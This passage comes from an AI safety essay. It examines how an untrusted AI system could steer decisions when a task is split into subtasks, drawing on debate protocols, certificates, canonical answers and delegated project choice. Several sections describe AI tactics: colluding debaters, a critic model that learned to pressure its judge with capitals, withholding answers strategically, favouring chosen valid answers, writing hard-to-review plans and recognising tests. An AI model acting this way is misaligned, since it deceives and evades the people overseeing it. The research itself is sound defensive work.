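Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If eight out of twelve do, a critic has to overturn two of the eight to remove the majority. Choosing the two at random overturns each of the eight with probability 1/4 but removes the majority every time. An error of 1/4 in each study becomes an error of 1 in the conclusion, so ρ is 4. For the river claim, where all three lines of evidence are sound and two are enough, ρ is only 1.5.

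A proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong, a 1% doubt about each step can make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 100. The estimator can therefore defeat a correct proof by expressing a small doubt about every step. The protocol errs on the side of safety, because a prover with only unstable arguments can't reliably win with any of them, including the correct ones.

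Barnes considers this a serious limit. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the first version, she praised the technical work but said that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original problem was telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked why the result shouldn't count for more, since obfuscation now threatens only the usefulness of debate and no longer its safety. They differ over how often true claims have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that enough independent evidence can make an argument stable, but people would have to judge whether the evidence is independent. More evidence also means more subclaims, each of which multiplies the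 exponential factor by eight.

The definition of stability has changed since 2025. The July 2026 version reports that three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The earlier definition limited errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others, while the corrected one limits errors in each subclaim's overall probability. These probabilities are very different in the argument with ten intervals, where each subclaim is 90% likely by itself but the tenth is certainly false once the other nine have turned out true. According to the acknowledgements, checking earlier versions of the proof in Lean showed that one author's understanding of them was incomplete.

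### What happened when researchers tried it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two language models as prover and estimator, in what they describe as the first full test of the protocol. The models debated whether a given answer to a question about a long text was correct. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims. The estimator learned by comparing its probabilities with those judgements, and the prover learned from rewards every fifth round of training.

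Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In the debate that Guan and Hou print, the subclaims drift away from the claims they should support, and the estimator answers close to 50% at every level.

Guan and Hou have too little evidence for blaming a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn. Most of the tests used a model with one billion parameters, and the largest model had eight billion, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. A prover that can't write relevant subclaims fails whatever its incentives are. The debates were also shallow, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about obfuscation. It does show that the protocol doesn't turn weak models into good decomposers.

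Simpler debates have worked better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes non-recursive debate training at Google DeepMind, in which one model solved mathematics problems, a second criticised the solution and a third judged it. When the solver was trained only on the judge's approval, with no critic, that approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy rose further and levelled off. Peak accuracy with the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval alone and training on the correct answers.

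The critic also learned to pressure the judge by using bold type and capital letters and insisting that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Accuracy collapsed in early trials that did not limit the length of its criticism, so the researchers had to impose a limit, which may also cut off long but valid objections.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested critics without training any models. It sampled many solutions and many criticisms from existing models and had a weaker model judge each pair. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. But choosing the most damaging of ten criticisms was not measurably better than using an ordinary one. The main test covered only 28 questions. The group considers the matter open and next wants to study protocols that split problems into subclaims.

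In all of these experiments, people had correct answers to compare with, and the critic attacked an answer or its reasoning. None of the experiments had a critic look for questions that a decomposer had left out.

### When every answer has a certificate

Certificates remove the kind of obfuscation that Barnes and Christiano found. A debater who claims that ten intervals contain no factor would have to submit a proof for each one, and no proof exists for the interval that does contain a factor. The honest side doesn't have to find the flaw, because the checker accepts the argument only if every part has a valid certificate. Certificates also work for long proofs that a single error would invalidate, which prover-estimator debate handles badly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols use Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for less exact ones.

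The estimator would have nothing to estimate in the town's nine certified figures. The council doesn't yet know whether those figures are enough to choose a plant, and the protocol assumes that question is already answered. Everyone gets the combining rule before the debate starts, so the prover can choose the subclaims but not what they imply together. For the town, that rule is the integration step, which nobody has written down. If the goal is formal, a composition check can replace the integration step, and the council needs no opponent.

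The 2025 version left more to people. In each round, a judge decides whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims fit its probability for the claim. This works if the judge understands how the subclaims bear on the claim, but she has to answer that hard question herself.

Barnes and Christiano encountered this question in their physics debates. Some dishonest debaters made arguments in which every claim was correct but the overall impression was false. The opponent had to contest one of the claims, even though none was wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a further question to each round, which the opponent could contest instead. It asks which answer is better given everything said in that round.

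The town could use the same remedy. The decomposer would have to claim that its nine figures are enough to justify plant C, and a critic could contest this by naming something missing, such as "Nobody has checked what this water does to the old pipes." The council can see why this short objection matters, and another certified subtask can settle how acidic the water is. If the council requires certificates from both the decomposer and the critic, neither can make up a fact, and writing in capital letters should be less effective.

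A critic's failure to find an omission is harder to interpret. The claim that no important question is missing resembles the claim that no interval contains a factor. One counterexample refutes it, but a failed search proves little, and no fast test shows whether an omission exists. Opponents can also raise trivial objections until the town runs out of time. Barnes and Christiano faced a similar problem and deducted a small part of a debater's score each time the debater chose which branch to pursue. A similar penalty would discourage trivial objections, but if it is too high, it will also discourage a serious objection that the critic is unsure about.

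### The choice of question

The theorem applies to a question that somebody else has chosen. If the council asks whether plant C costs less than plant A over thirty years, both sides can debate honestly and reach the right answer, which is yes. The protocol doesn't reward either side for saying that the town should have asked about lead. A decomposer that also chooses the questions can still steer the project, even if debate makes all its answers honest.

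An honest system can still choose among correct answers, as with the bills that share a date. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, treat this as a separate problem. A system could give only acceptable solutions to open-ended tasks, such as programming or research advice, and still use its choice among them for its own ends over time. They propose another game between two systems, designed so that at equilibrium neither exploits that freedom.

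The theorem is also limited to averages over many questions, so a prover could answer 99.9% of them correctly and still be wrong about the waterworks. This is acceptable when single mistakes do little harm, but the town will build only one plant and depend on it for decades.

### Two systems with the same aim

The two systems must also be closely matched. In reply to a comment, Irving explained that the estimator needs the prover's knowledge, which it could have if, for example, both are copies of the same model and the estimator has access to the same information. If the prover is much stronger, it can use arguments the estimator can't answer.

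A copy is also the opponent most likely to share the prover's aims. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win, and that systems that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that don't collude and keeping them that way through training. That is a large assumption for the town, which doesn't trust its system to begin with.

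The council could hire a critic from a different developer, which would be less likely to share the decomposer's aim. But a different model may be weaker in water chemistry and so miss the problem with the pipes. A copy of the decomposer would have the same knowledge, but if the decomposer favours plant C, the copy probably does too. The council could then hear a long debate about energy use that never mentioned lead.

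## What happens when people or fixed programs choose the subtasks?

The council doesn't need a critic to watch the decomposer if the AI system never chooses the subtasks. Its engineers can write the subtasks, or use a program that always splits the work in the same way, and the AI system then only answers them. Researchers have built several systems like this, mostly to get better work out of a model rather than to guard against a hostile one, so their results concern quality more than steering.

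### Teaching a model with split questions

In iterated amplification, a person who can't answer a hard question alone divides it into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI model and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful for the next, slightly harder question. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how a person might use this method to compare two designs for a public transport system. She would ask about the cost, usefulness and risks of each design, then weigh the answers herself, because that involves value judgements.

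In the experiments, however, a hand-written program took the person's place and split five kinds of artificial problem. One is to find where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle of 64 items many times. To find its position after 40 shuffles, the program first gets its position after 20, then gets where an item starting from there would be after another 20. The model began with random answers, learned the shortest cases first, and used them to learn longer ones.

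The model trained by amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers needed tens of millions of solved examples, while amplification called the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. Showing a model how to split problems can therefore take far fewer examples than showing it the solutions.

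Christiano and colleagues say that these experiments give no evidence about whether people can split real problems. The method also gives people less control than it seems to, because they choose the subtasks only during training. The trained model answers in a single step and may have learned a quite different way of solving the problem. The town would receive a recommendation with no certificates and no subtasks to inspect.

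### Summarising a book in pieces

OpenAI applied a similar idea to a harder task three years later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, to summarise whole novels. A fixed program cut each book into chunks. The model summarised every chunk, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts. The training rewarded each summary only for its own quality, as under MONA.

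The researchers tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, as human-written summaries sometimes did. On average, though, the model did much worse than people, and its summaries often read like lists of events. In its best summary of Barack Obama's presidential memoir, an earlier version trained only to imitate people wrote two sentences about a woman named Laura who had breast cancer.

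Splitting the books into sections caused some of the errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw too little of it and reported a marriage proposal. Summaries may also omit a detail in a mystery that seems unimportant until the last chapter, or a resentment that grows too slowly to stand out in any one chapter. Raters would not have caught such omissions in the intermediate summaries, because they judged each one only against the text the model had received. Mistakes also accumulated from one level to the next, so whole-book summaries scored lower than any of the separate steps.

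Wu and colleagues also found that the final summary changed considerably when they moved the boundaries between chunks at random. Someone could therefore steer the result by trying many sets of boundaries and keeping the summary they liked best. To prevent this, people who use a fixed program should also fix its settings before they see any answers.

### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle using a system called MAKER and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

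MAKER uses a strategy that people supplied. For every move, it gives the model this strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting arrangement. The system repeats the prompt until one answer has three more votes than any other, then puts that answer's move and arrangement into the next prompt.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and one particular wrong answer otherwise. If the winner must lead by *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

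*pᵏ*/(*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*).

The table applies this to a model that is wrong once in a thousand attempts, which is roughly how often GPT-4.1-mini erred.

| Lead required | Chance of error at each step | Chance of no error in the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Voting lowers accuracy if the model usually makes the same mistake. At a step where the model is right only 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct result to 23%. The calculation also assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. In a trial that ran 10,000 sampled steps twice, no step went wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, a few steps were much harder for the model than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER discarded very long or badly formatted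 answers because they often meant the model was confused, and this reduced repeated mistakes.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Under the given strategy, each step has exactly one right answer, so a program can count votes by matching identical replies. The model needs to know only the current arrangement, and the researchers could measure its error rate in advance because they knew every correct move. They acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan rather than devise one.

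Meyerson and colleagues suggest that tiny steps could also improve safety, because each call receives little information about the project and has less opportunity to collude with the others. This is plausible if calls must exchange messages to collude. But every vote came from the same model, and a model with a hidden aim could give the same wrong answer each time without any messages. Voting would then confirm the wrong answer. In this puzzle a certificate is a better defence, because a short program can check that every move is legal and that the disks end up on the right peg.

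### Giving the determinate parts to ordinary code

Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, proposes to keep much of the work away from the model altogether. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the parts of the task that have a determinate answer, and let ordinary code solve them.
2. Leave only the remaining parts to the model.
3. Show the model the code's results as fixed facts, so that it decides as little as possible.
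4. Check the model's output with code wherever a check exists.
5. Accept the model's judgement where no code can do the job.

Gowda tested this in a program for editing 3D scenes. If a user asks it to turn the table legs red, the program must work out which objects to change, which operation to apply and what value to use. In the baseline, a model did all of this. In the new version, code picked the objects and the operation, and split requests that contained several operations, unless the request was ambiguous. The table compares the smallest of nine models, which has about half a billion parameters, with Claude Fable 5.1, which had the best overall score.

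| Part of the task | Test cases | Smallest model, before | Smallest model, after | Fable 5.1, before | Fable 5.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the objects | 22 | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Picking the operation | 22 | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Extracting the values | 22 | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Splitting requests | 13 | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Naming unlabelled objects | 9 | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
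| All | 88 | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

The smallest model improved greatly, but the best one gained only a point overall. The code got the operation wrong in three of 22 cases, whereas Fable had been right in all of them. Six of the nine models did better at this part before the code took it over. There were few test cases, most of the larger models were run only once, and Gowda measured the method in only one kind of software.

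When the model is untrusted, the more important result is that all nine models got the same score for picking the operation, and eight of the nine got the same score for picking the objects. A model cannot influence a choice that code makes before calling it. The code can still be wrong, but its mistakes are repeatable, so engineers can find and fix them.

The model continued to name unlabelled objects, and its scores on that task still depended on its size. The code finds table legs by looking for objects labelled as table legs, so an untrusted model that supplies the labels can influence what the code does. In the town, code could add up thirty years of running costs for each plant and compare every pair. But if the AI system had sorted other towns' invoices into "energy", "repairs" and "unrelated", it could make plant C look cheap by putting some of plant C's repairs under "unrelated".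 Gowda's system avoids this by having people write the labels, which is part of the work the method requires.

### Eight correct answers to every question

Suppose the town's engineers divide the pipe network into 100 subtasks. In each one, the solver must find a route for a single pipe that stays below a maximum cost and keeps enough pressure, and a program checks both. If eight routes pass the check in every subtask, the solver can choose among 8¹⁰⁰ valid combinations, which is 300 bits of choice, or three per subtask.

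Most of this freedom may be harmless. If the eight routes differ only in which side of the street they follow, it doesn't matter which one the solver picks. But if some routes lead towards the site of plant C, the solver can make C the cheapest plant to connect by favouring those routes in every subtask. The engineers later compare the connection costs, correctly find that C is the cheapest, and recommend it. The solver has then determined which plant they recommend, even though they chose all the subtasks.

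The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of the danger. With 300 bits the solver could spell out a message of about 60 letters, but choosing one of three plants takes fewer than two bits. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes an oracle that can transmit only limited information, and another that chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it, so that it has no reason to manipulate its readers. A limit on each answer helps less in a project with a hundred answers, because small choices add up.

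The engineers can test whether the solver's freedom to choose routes matters by replacing some of its routes with other valid ones and checking whether the ranking of the plants changes. If it does, they need a rule that takes the choice away from the solver.

### A rule that leaves one answer

A rule can make one valid answer canonical, meaning that people will accept only that one. For the pipes, the canonical answer could be the cheapest route, with ties going to whichever comes first in a numbered list. The engineers should settle the rule and the numbering before they see any answers, since a list that began with the routes nearest plant C would favour C.

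Checking that an answer is canonical is often harder than checking that it is valid. One calculation shows that a route keeps enough pressure, but showing that it is the cheapest requires ruling out every cheaper route. A program can do this for eight routes, but hardly for all the ways to lay a hundred pipes. The scheme in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, which extracts the shortest proof one bit at a time, has the same difficulty, because a valid proof confirms a "yes", but a "no" may only mean that the system withheld an answer.

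*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes using interactive proofs to confirm the "no" answers. In such a proof, a checker with little computing power asks questions that the solver can't predict, and will almost certainly catch a false claim. In principle, these proofs work for any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, including finding the first valid answer in a list. The post leaves open how much extra work the solver would have to do.

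Computer scientists have studied the general problem. Goldwasser (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, describes proofs in which a malicious solver has only a small chance of getting the checker to output any solution other than the canonical one. One example is matching the points of two networks so that their connections coincide. Several matchings may work, and the canonical one is the first in alphabetical order. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) adds protocols for problems that computers can already solve reasonably fast. In these protocols, checking that a solution is canonical takes much less time than finding one with the best known method, and the solver's work remains manageable. These results cover particular classes of mathematical problem, so the engineers would still need a protocol that fits their own problem.

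### Letting chance decide

The engineers could also pick one of the valid answers at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses a related method called quantilization, in which an agent picks at random among options that are good enough instead of looking for the best one. It compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random apple is probably fine, but someone who searches for an extreme apple may pick the rotten one.

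Random choice does little to protect the town from faults that are common among valid answers, but it does protect against harm that requires many coordinated answers. Suppose one valid route in eight has a hidden fault. With 100 random draws, the engineers should expect 12 or 13 faulty pipes, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 600,000. If harm instead requires one particular route out of eight in each of ten subtasks, random draws will produce that combination about once in a billion projects, while a hostile solver could produce it every time.

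The heap must also come from a trusted source, a problem *Embedded Agency* raises too. If the solver supplies the eight routes, it can choose eight that all lead to plant C. A trusted program can list the routes when there are few. For larger problems, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* outlines a method that needs no list. People add random conditions, such as requiring the digits in certain positions of the answer to add up to an even number. Each condition excludes about half of the valid answers, so three conditions leave about one of the eight. If none or several remain, people adjust the conditions and try again. Once exactly one answer can pass, the solver can safely be allowed to send it because it has no others to choose from. Christiano estimated that about 80 questions would be enough for a proof a trillion bits long. With an interactive proof that no second answer exists,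 the method wouldn't depend on his rewards and punishments to keep the solver honest.

### When no answer comes back

None of these rules can force the solver to answer. Silence is in effect a ninth option in every subtask, which raises the solver's freedom from 300 bits to about 317. Requiring a canonical answer cuts this to at most 100 bits, since the solver can then only give that answer or stay silent. That is still more than enough to steer the engineers' decisions. If the solver certifies a filter design for plant C and returns nothing for plant B, the engineers may conclude that B's filters are a problem and drop plant B. But a missing proof doesn't show that no proof exists, and the solver may have withheld one.

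A system could withhold certain answers so that its users ask different questions and gradually arrive at the plan it prefers. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this "strategic non-cooperation" and considers it a potentially fatal obstacle. Fixing when answers are delivered, as Alice did in her dialogue with Bob, stops the system from signaling through delays, but the post offers only partial remedies for withheld answers.

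One option is to use several solvers. Certificates make this more effective than MAKER's voting, because the engineers don't need a majority. If one solver finds a valid filter design for B, it doesn't matter if all the others return nothing. The solvers must not share an aim, so copies of one model add little. Even solvers with different aims might cooperate. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined systems that each want something different, such as paperclips, staples or buckets. They all withhold ordinary proofs, because each would gain a little from a future system that served all of their goals. Christiano replied that his scheme needed systems that value their reward now above world domination later. Nobody can yet verify that a system they don't trust has this preference.

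If the solver finds no filter design for B within the price limit, the engineers can ask it to prove that none exists. A valid proof settles the question, and without one the engineers know it is still open. This works only for questions precise enough to have a proof either way.

A record of failures helps catch solvers that often withhold answers. The engineers can log every subtask, the time allowed and the result, and mix in problems they know are solvable. A solver that withholds one answer in ten has a 12% chance of passing 20 of these tests and a 0.5% chance of passing 50. But one that withholds one in a hundred would pass all 50 about 60% of the time, and one that recognises the tests would always pass. A careful solver needs to fail only on the subtask that decides between B and C. Comparing its failures with the difficulty of each subtask could reveal more, though the post notes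 that this isn't completely safe unless people can predict the difficulty reliably.

The most dependable remedy is to decide in advance what the engineers will do after a failure. The post suggests fixing the whole sequence of questions, including how each one depends on earlier responses. This prevents the solver from drawing people into a plan they never considered, but it doesn't make every plan safe. If the town's rule is to drop any plant without a certified filter design, the solver can eliminate B by staying silent. If the rule is to have an engineer assess that plant by ordinary methods, the town loses time and money but learns nothing about B from the silence. The post acknowledges that fixing the questions might be a severe handicap, because people may not know enough at the start to plan how to get what they want.

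### Poor choices by trusted people

Even well-intentioned people can choose the wrong subtasks. The town's engineers may forget the old pipes as easily as an AI system may conceal them. A fixed program can also apply a rule where it doesn't belong. Gowda thinks the hardest judgement in the method is telling which parts of a task have determinate answers. Gowda gives the example of animation software that finds a digital skeleton's bones by name and fails when the names are unusual.

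People who choose the subtasks also need to know which ones the solver can manage. Before the full run, MAKER tested several models on sample steps and used the results to choose a model and decide how large a vote lead to require before accepting an answer. This was safe because the researchers knew the right answers and could tell a real mistake from bad luck. The town's engineers, by contrast, would know only which subtasks came back with a certificate.

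Suppose the engineers ask for a proof that plant B's filters meet the legal standard at every flow rate, and the solver returns nothing. They split the question into ten ranges of flow, and it certifies nine. They divide the tenth range again, with no result, while every request about plant C succeeds at once. After a month the file on C is complete, and the one on B has a gap that nobody can explain. The engineers wrote every question, but they decided what to ask next based on the solver's failures. They can limit the solver's influence by judging feasibility from other sources, such as older software they trust or what other towns have proved.

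As the AI system improves, people will be more tempted to ask it directly for subtasks. Christiano and colleagues expected that people might eventually let a sophisticated model identify useful subquestions too. Meyerson and colleagues have tried a version of MAKER in which some model calls propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. If an engineer asks the AI system which subtasks it could solve and then writes those down, the system has proposed much of the decomposition.

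## Can the AI system propose the subtasks while people approve them?

The town could make this arrangement official by having the AI system draft a list of subtasks, which the engineers would approve, edit or reject before any work starts. The town would benefit from the system's information about what it can solve, and the engineers would make the final decision. The value of their review depends on how well they can judge a plan and what they know about the other plans the system could have proposed.

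### Splitting the work until every part can be checked

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a rule for such plans called "contract-first decomposition". The delegator (the person or system that hands out the work) assigns a task only if there is a precise way to verify its result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece fits a check that someone can run, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

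The delegator may propose several ways to split the whole task, find out who could do each part, and collect estimates of cost, duration and chance of success. It chooses one proposal and keeps the others in case circumstances change. It also marks some parts for people, either because AI agents do them unreliably or because the field requires human judgement. Before work starts, the delegator and the worker agree on a contract that sets out what the result must achieve, how to verify it, and what happens if the worker fails.

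Which plant is best for the town is too subjective to check, so the rule would split the question. Thirty-year costs can be certified, but the builder's reliability can't, so the rule would split reliability into whether the builder finished its last ten projects on time and whether it has enough money to finish this one. Records can confirm both answers, yet a builder with a good record and enough money may still abandon the job. The rule makes each part checkable but doesn't ensure that the parts together answer the original question. The town would still need a composition check, or a person to judge whether the records show that the builder is reliable.

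Tomašev and colleagues offer a framework but no experiment, so nobody knows how often this splitting would end in useful parts. They also leave open who does the splitting. The delegator may be a person or an AI system, it may have specialised agents split the task, and a worker may be allowed to divide its own task further. If an untrusted system does the splitting, the rule prevents it from submitting answers that nobody can verify, but the system still chooses the questions. It also chooses which parts to mark for people, as GPT-5-mini did in the gardening conversation experiment.

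### The right to decide and the power to decide

Human approval of the subtasks can be a formality. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate recommends a project, and his superior may overrule him. Each may or may not learn what the possible projects are worth. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves whatever he recommends, because choosing without that information could turn out much worse. He then has real authority, even though she keeps the formal right to overrule him.

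Let *E* be the chance that the engineers learn enough to choose for themselves, and *e* the chance that the AI system does. The system's choice prevails with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose *e* is 90%. If the engineers have a week to study one plan, *E* might be 80%, and the system's choice prevails 18% of the time. If they have to approve ten plans that week, *E* might drop to 10%, and the system's choice prevails 81% of the time, even though the engineers have the same right to refuse.

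Aghion and Tirole count overload and urgency among the causes of such a shift. They remark that outside examiners who get involved only after a thesis is finished usually have to accept it. An AI system can write plans much faster than people can study them, so the engineers may be overloaded most of the time. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to find out how many AI agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error.

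The subordinate also affects how much his superior learns. If he shares information that makes her investigation easier, she is more likely to choose for herself. This helps him if he would have found nothing to recommend, but hurts him if he would have got his favourite. In the model he gains from sharing only if *β* > *e*, where *β* is the average value to him of her favourite, as a fraction of the value of his own. With *e* at 90%, the system gains from sharing only if the engineers' favourite plan is worth more than 90% as much to it as its own. A system with very different aims therefore has a reason to write plans that are hard to review. The engineers can respond by rejecting any plan they can't follow, much as the strictest overseer under MONA approves only steps that she could use herself.

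One argument for interfering less is that a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him makes less effort to find good projects. This matters less with an AI system than with an employee, because the town can run the system for longer if it needs more ideas. But a system with its own aims might withhold plans that it expects the engineers to change.

The superior in the model approves blindly because she expects the recommended project to be better than nothing. Engineers can't assume that of an untrusted system's proposals, so refusing may be the better default. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that even an uninformed superior can use her veto if some projects would do harm and the subordinate can prove that his would not. She withholds approval until she sees the proof. Certificates let the engineers do the same, but only for harms they have thought to specify.

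### Why it can pay to refuse a useful plan

Even engineers who can judge a plan perfectly see only what the system proposes. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study an approver who can verify the proposed project but doesn't know which others were available. He announces in advance which projects he will permit, and the proposer picks the permitted one she likes best.

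For example, suppose there are two plans for studying the town's waterworks. Plan X is worth 4 to the town and 10 to the AI system, and plan Y is worth 10 to the town and 4 to the system. Each plan is feasible with probability one half, independently of the other, and only the system knows which are feasible.

| Feasible plans | Chance | Worth to the town if it permits both | Worth to the town if it refuses X |
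|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1/4 | 4 | 10 |
| Only X | 1/4 | 4 | 0 |
| Only Y | 1/4 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 4.5 | 5 |

If the town permits both, the system proposes X whenever it can. The town does better on average by refusing X, but it then gets nothing a quarter of the time, when X is the only feasible plan and would have been useful. Engineers who could see every feasible plan would choose Y when possible and X otherwise, for an average value of 6.

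In a 2008 version of the paper, Armstrong and Vickers prove that the approver should forbid some beneficial projects if the proposer sometimes has more than one project to choose from. Forbidding a project that is only just worth approving loses the approver almost nothing, and it sometimes leads the proposer to pick another permitted project that the approver values more. The approver should demand more of a project when the proposer stands to gain more from it. Under some further conditions, the approver should also permit a smaller share of projects when the proposer has more to choose from.

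In the example, if each plan is feasible with probability *p*, permitting both is worth 14*p* − 10*p*² on average and refusing X is worth 10*p*. Refusing X is therefore better when *p* exceeds 40%.

| Chance that each plan is feasible | Permit both | Refuse X | Engineers see every plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 9.0 | 9.4 |

A more capable system would probably find more feasible plans. If the town permits both plans, it gains nothing from an increase from 50% to 90%, because the system uses its wider choice to propose X more often. The engineers should therefore become stricter as the system improves, although most people become less strict with an assistant that keeps doing well.

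This is hard to apply to an untrusted system because the model assumes that the approver can see what a project is worth to the proposer, and the engineers may not know that the system prefers X. If the system shares the town's preferences, permitting both plans is worth 6 to the town, and refusing X lowers that by 1. If the system prefers X, refusing X gains the town only 0.5. With feasibility at 50%, the engineers should therefore refuse X only if they think the system is more than two-thirds likely to prefer it. The engineers must also be able to tell what a plan is worth to the town, which is hard when the plan is a list of questions, because they can approve nine good questions without noticing that a tenth is missing.

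### Asking for more than one proposal

The engineers can also approve X only some of the time. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2023) let the approver accept some projects with a certain probability. Suppose the engineers always approve Y and approve X with a probability of 40%. Proposing X is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the system, the same as proposing Y, so it loses nothing by proposing Y whenever Y is feasible. (A probability just under 40% would make it strictly prefer Y.) The town gets 5.4 on average, which is more than it gets if the engineers always refuse X.

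Guo and Shmaya don't assume that the approver knows how likely each project is to be available. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the value of the best available project and the value the approver can expect to get. With the 40% rule, the worst case is that only X is available. The town could have had 4 and gets 1.6 on average, so its regret is 2.4.

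The town can reduce this regret by allowing the system to propose both plans. If the system proposes only X, the engineers approve it with probability 4/7. If it proposes both, they choose Y with probability 5/7 and X with probability 2/7. The system can expect about 5.7 either way, so it has no reason to hide Y, and the town's regret is never more than about 1.7. The second proposal helps because the engineers can approve Y instead of rejecting everything. In a 2022 version of the paper, Guo and Shmaya show that allowing two proposals achieves as low a worst-case regret as allowing any number. The proposer submits the project it wants and the approver's favourite among the available projects.

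The rule works only if the engineers can reject every proposal. If they must accept one, the system can get X by proposing it alone. The engineers must also follow the lottery when it rejects a useful plan or picks the worse of two, which an elected council might find hard to explain. Without such a rule, several proposals from one system give little protection, because the system can list the plan it favours with two poor ones and let the engineers choose freely.

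Rival proposals from independent systems remove the need for a lottery. Suppose one system prefers X, another prefers Y, and both know which plans are feasible. The second will propose Y whenever Y is feasible, so the town gets 6 on average, as if the engineers could see everything. The engineers don't need to know which system prefers which plan. But if both systems prefer X, the average falls back to 4.5.

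The engineers can also merge lists of subtasks from rival systems. If each of two systems leaves out the question about the old pipes 30% of the time, and their omissions are independent, both leave it out 9% of the time. Two copies of one model might share every omission, in which case both would still leave it out 30% of the time. A merged list is longer, which adds to the engineers' overload, but they can save time by starting with the questions that appear on only one list, since these show where the systems differ on what matters.

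### Do people improve the plans they see?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people correct an AI system's plans. The researchers recruited 248 people online and gave each six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, in a simulated environment. GPT-3.5-turbo, by then an old OpenAI model, wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and carried it out. The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One could edit the plans, another could correct the actions as the model carried them out, a third could do both, and the last could do neither.

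Three of the initial plans were correct and three had flaws. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. The table compares the 63 people who could do neither with the 61 who could only edit plans.

| Task | Plan quality, no editing | Plan quality, editing | Correct results, no editing | Correct results, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment (flawed plan) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
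| TV repair (flawed plan) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Alarm (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Flights (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 | 54% | 47% |

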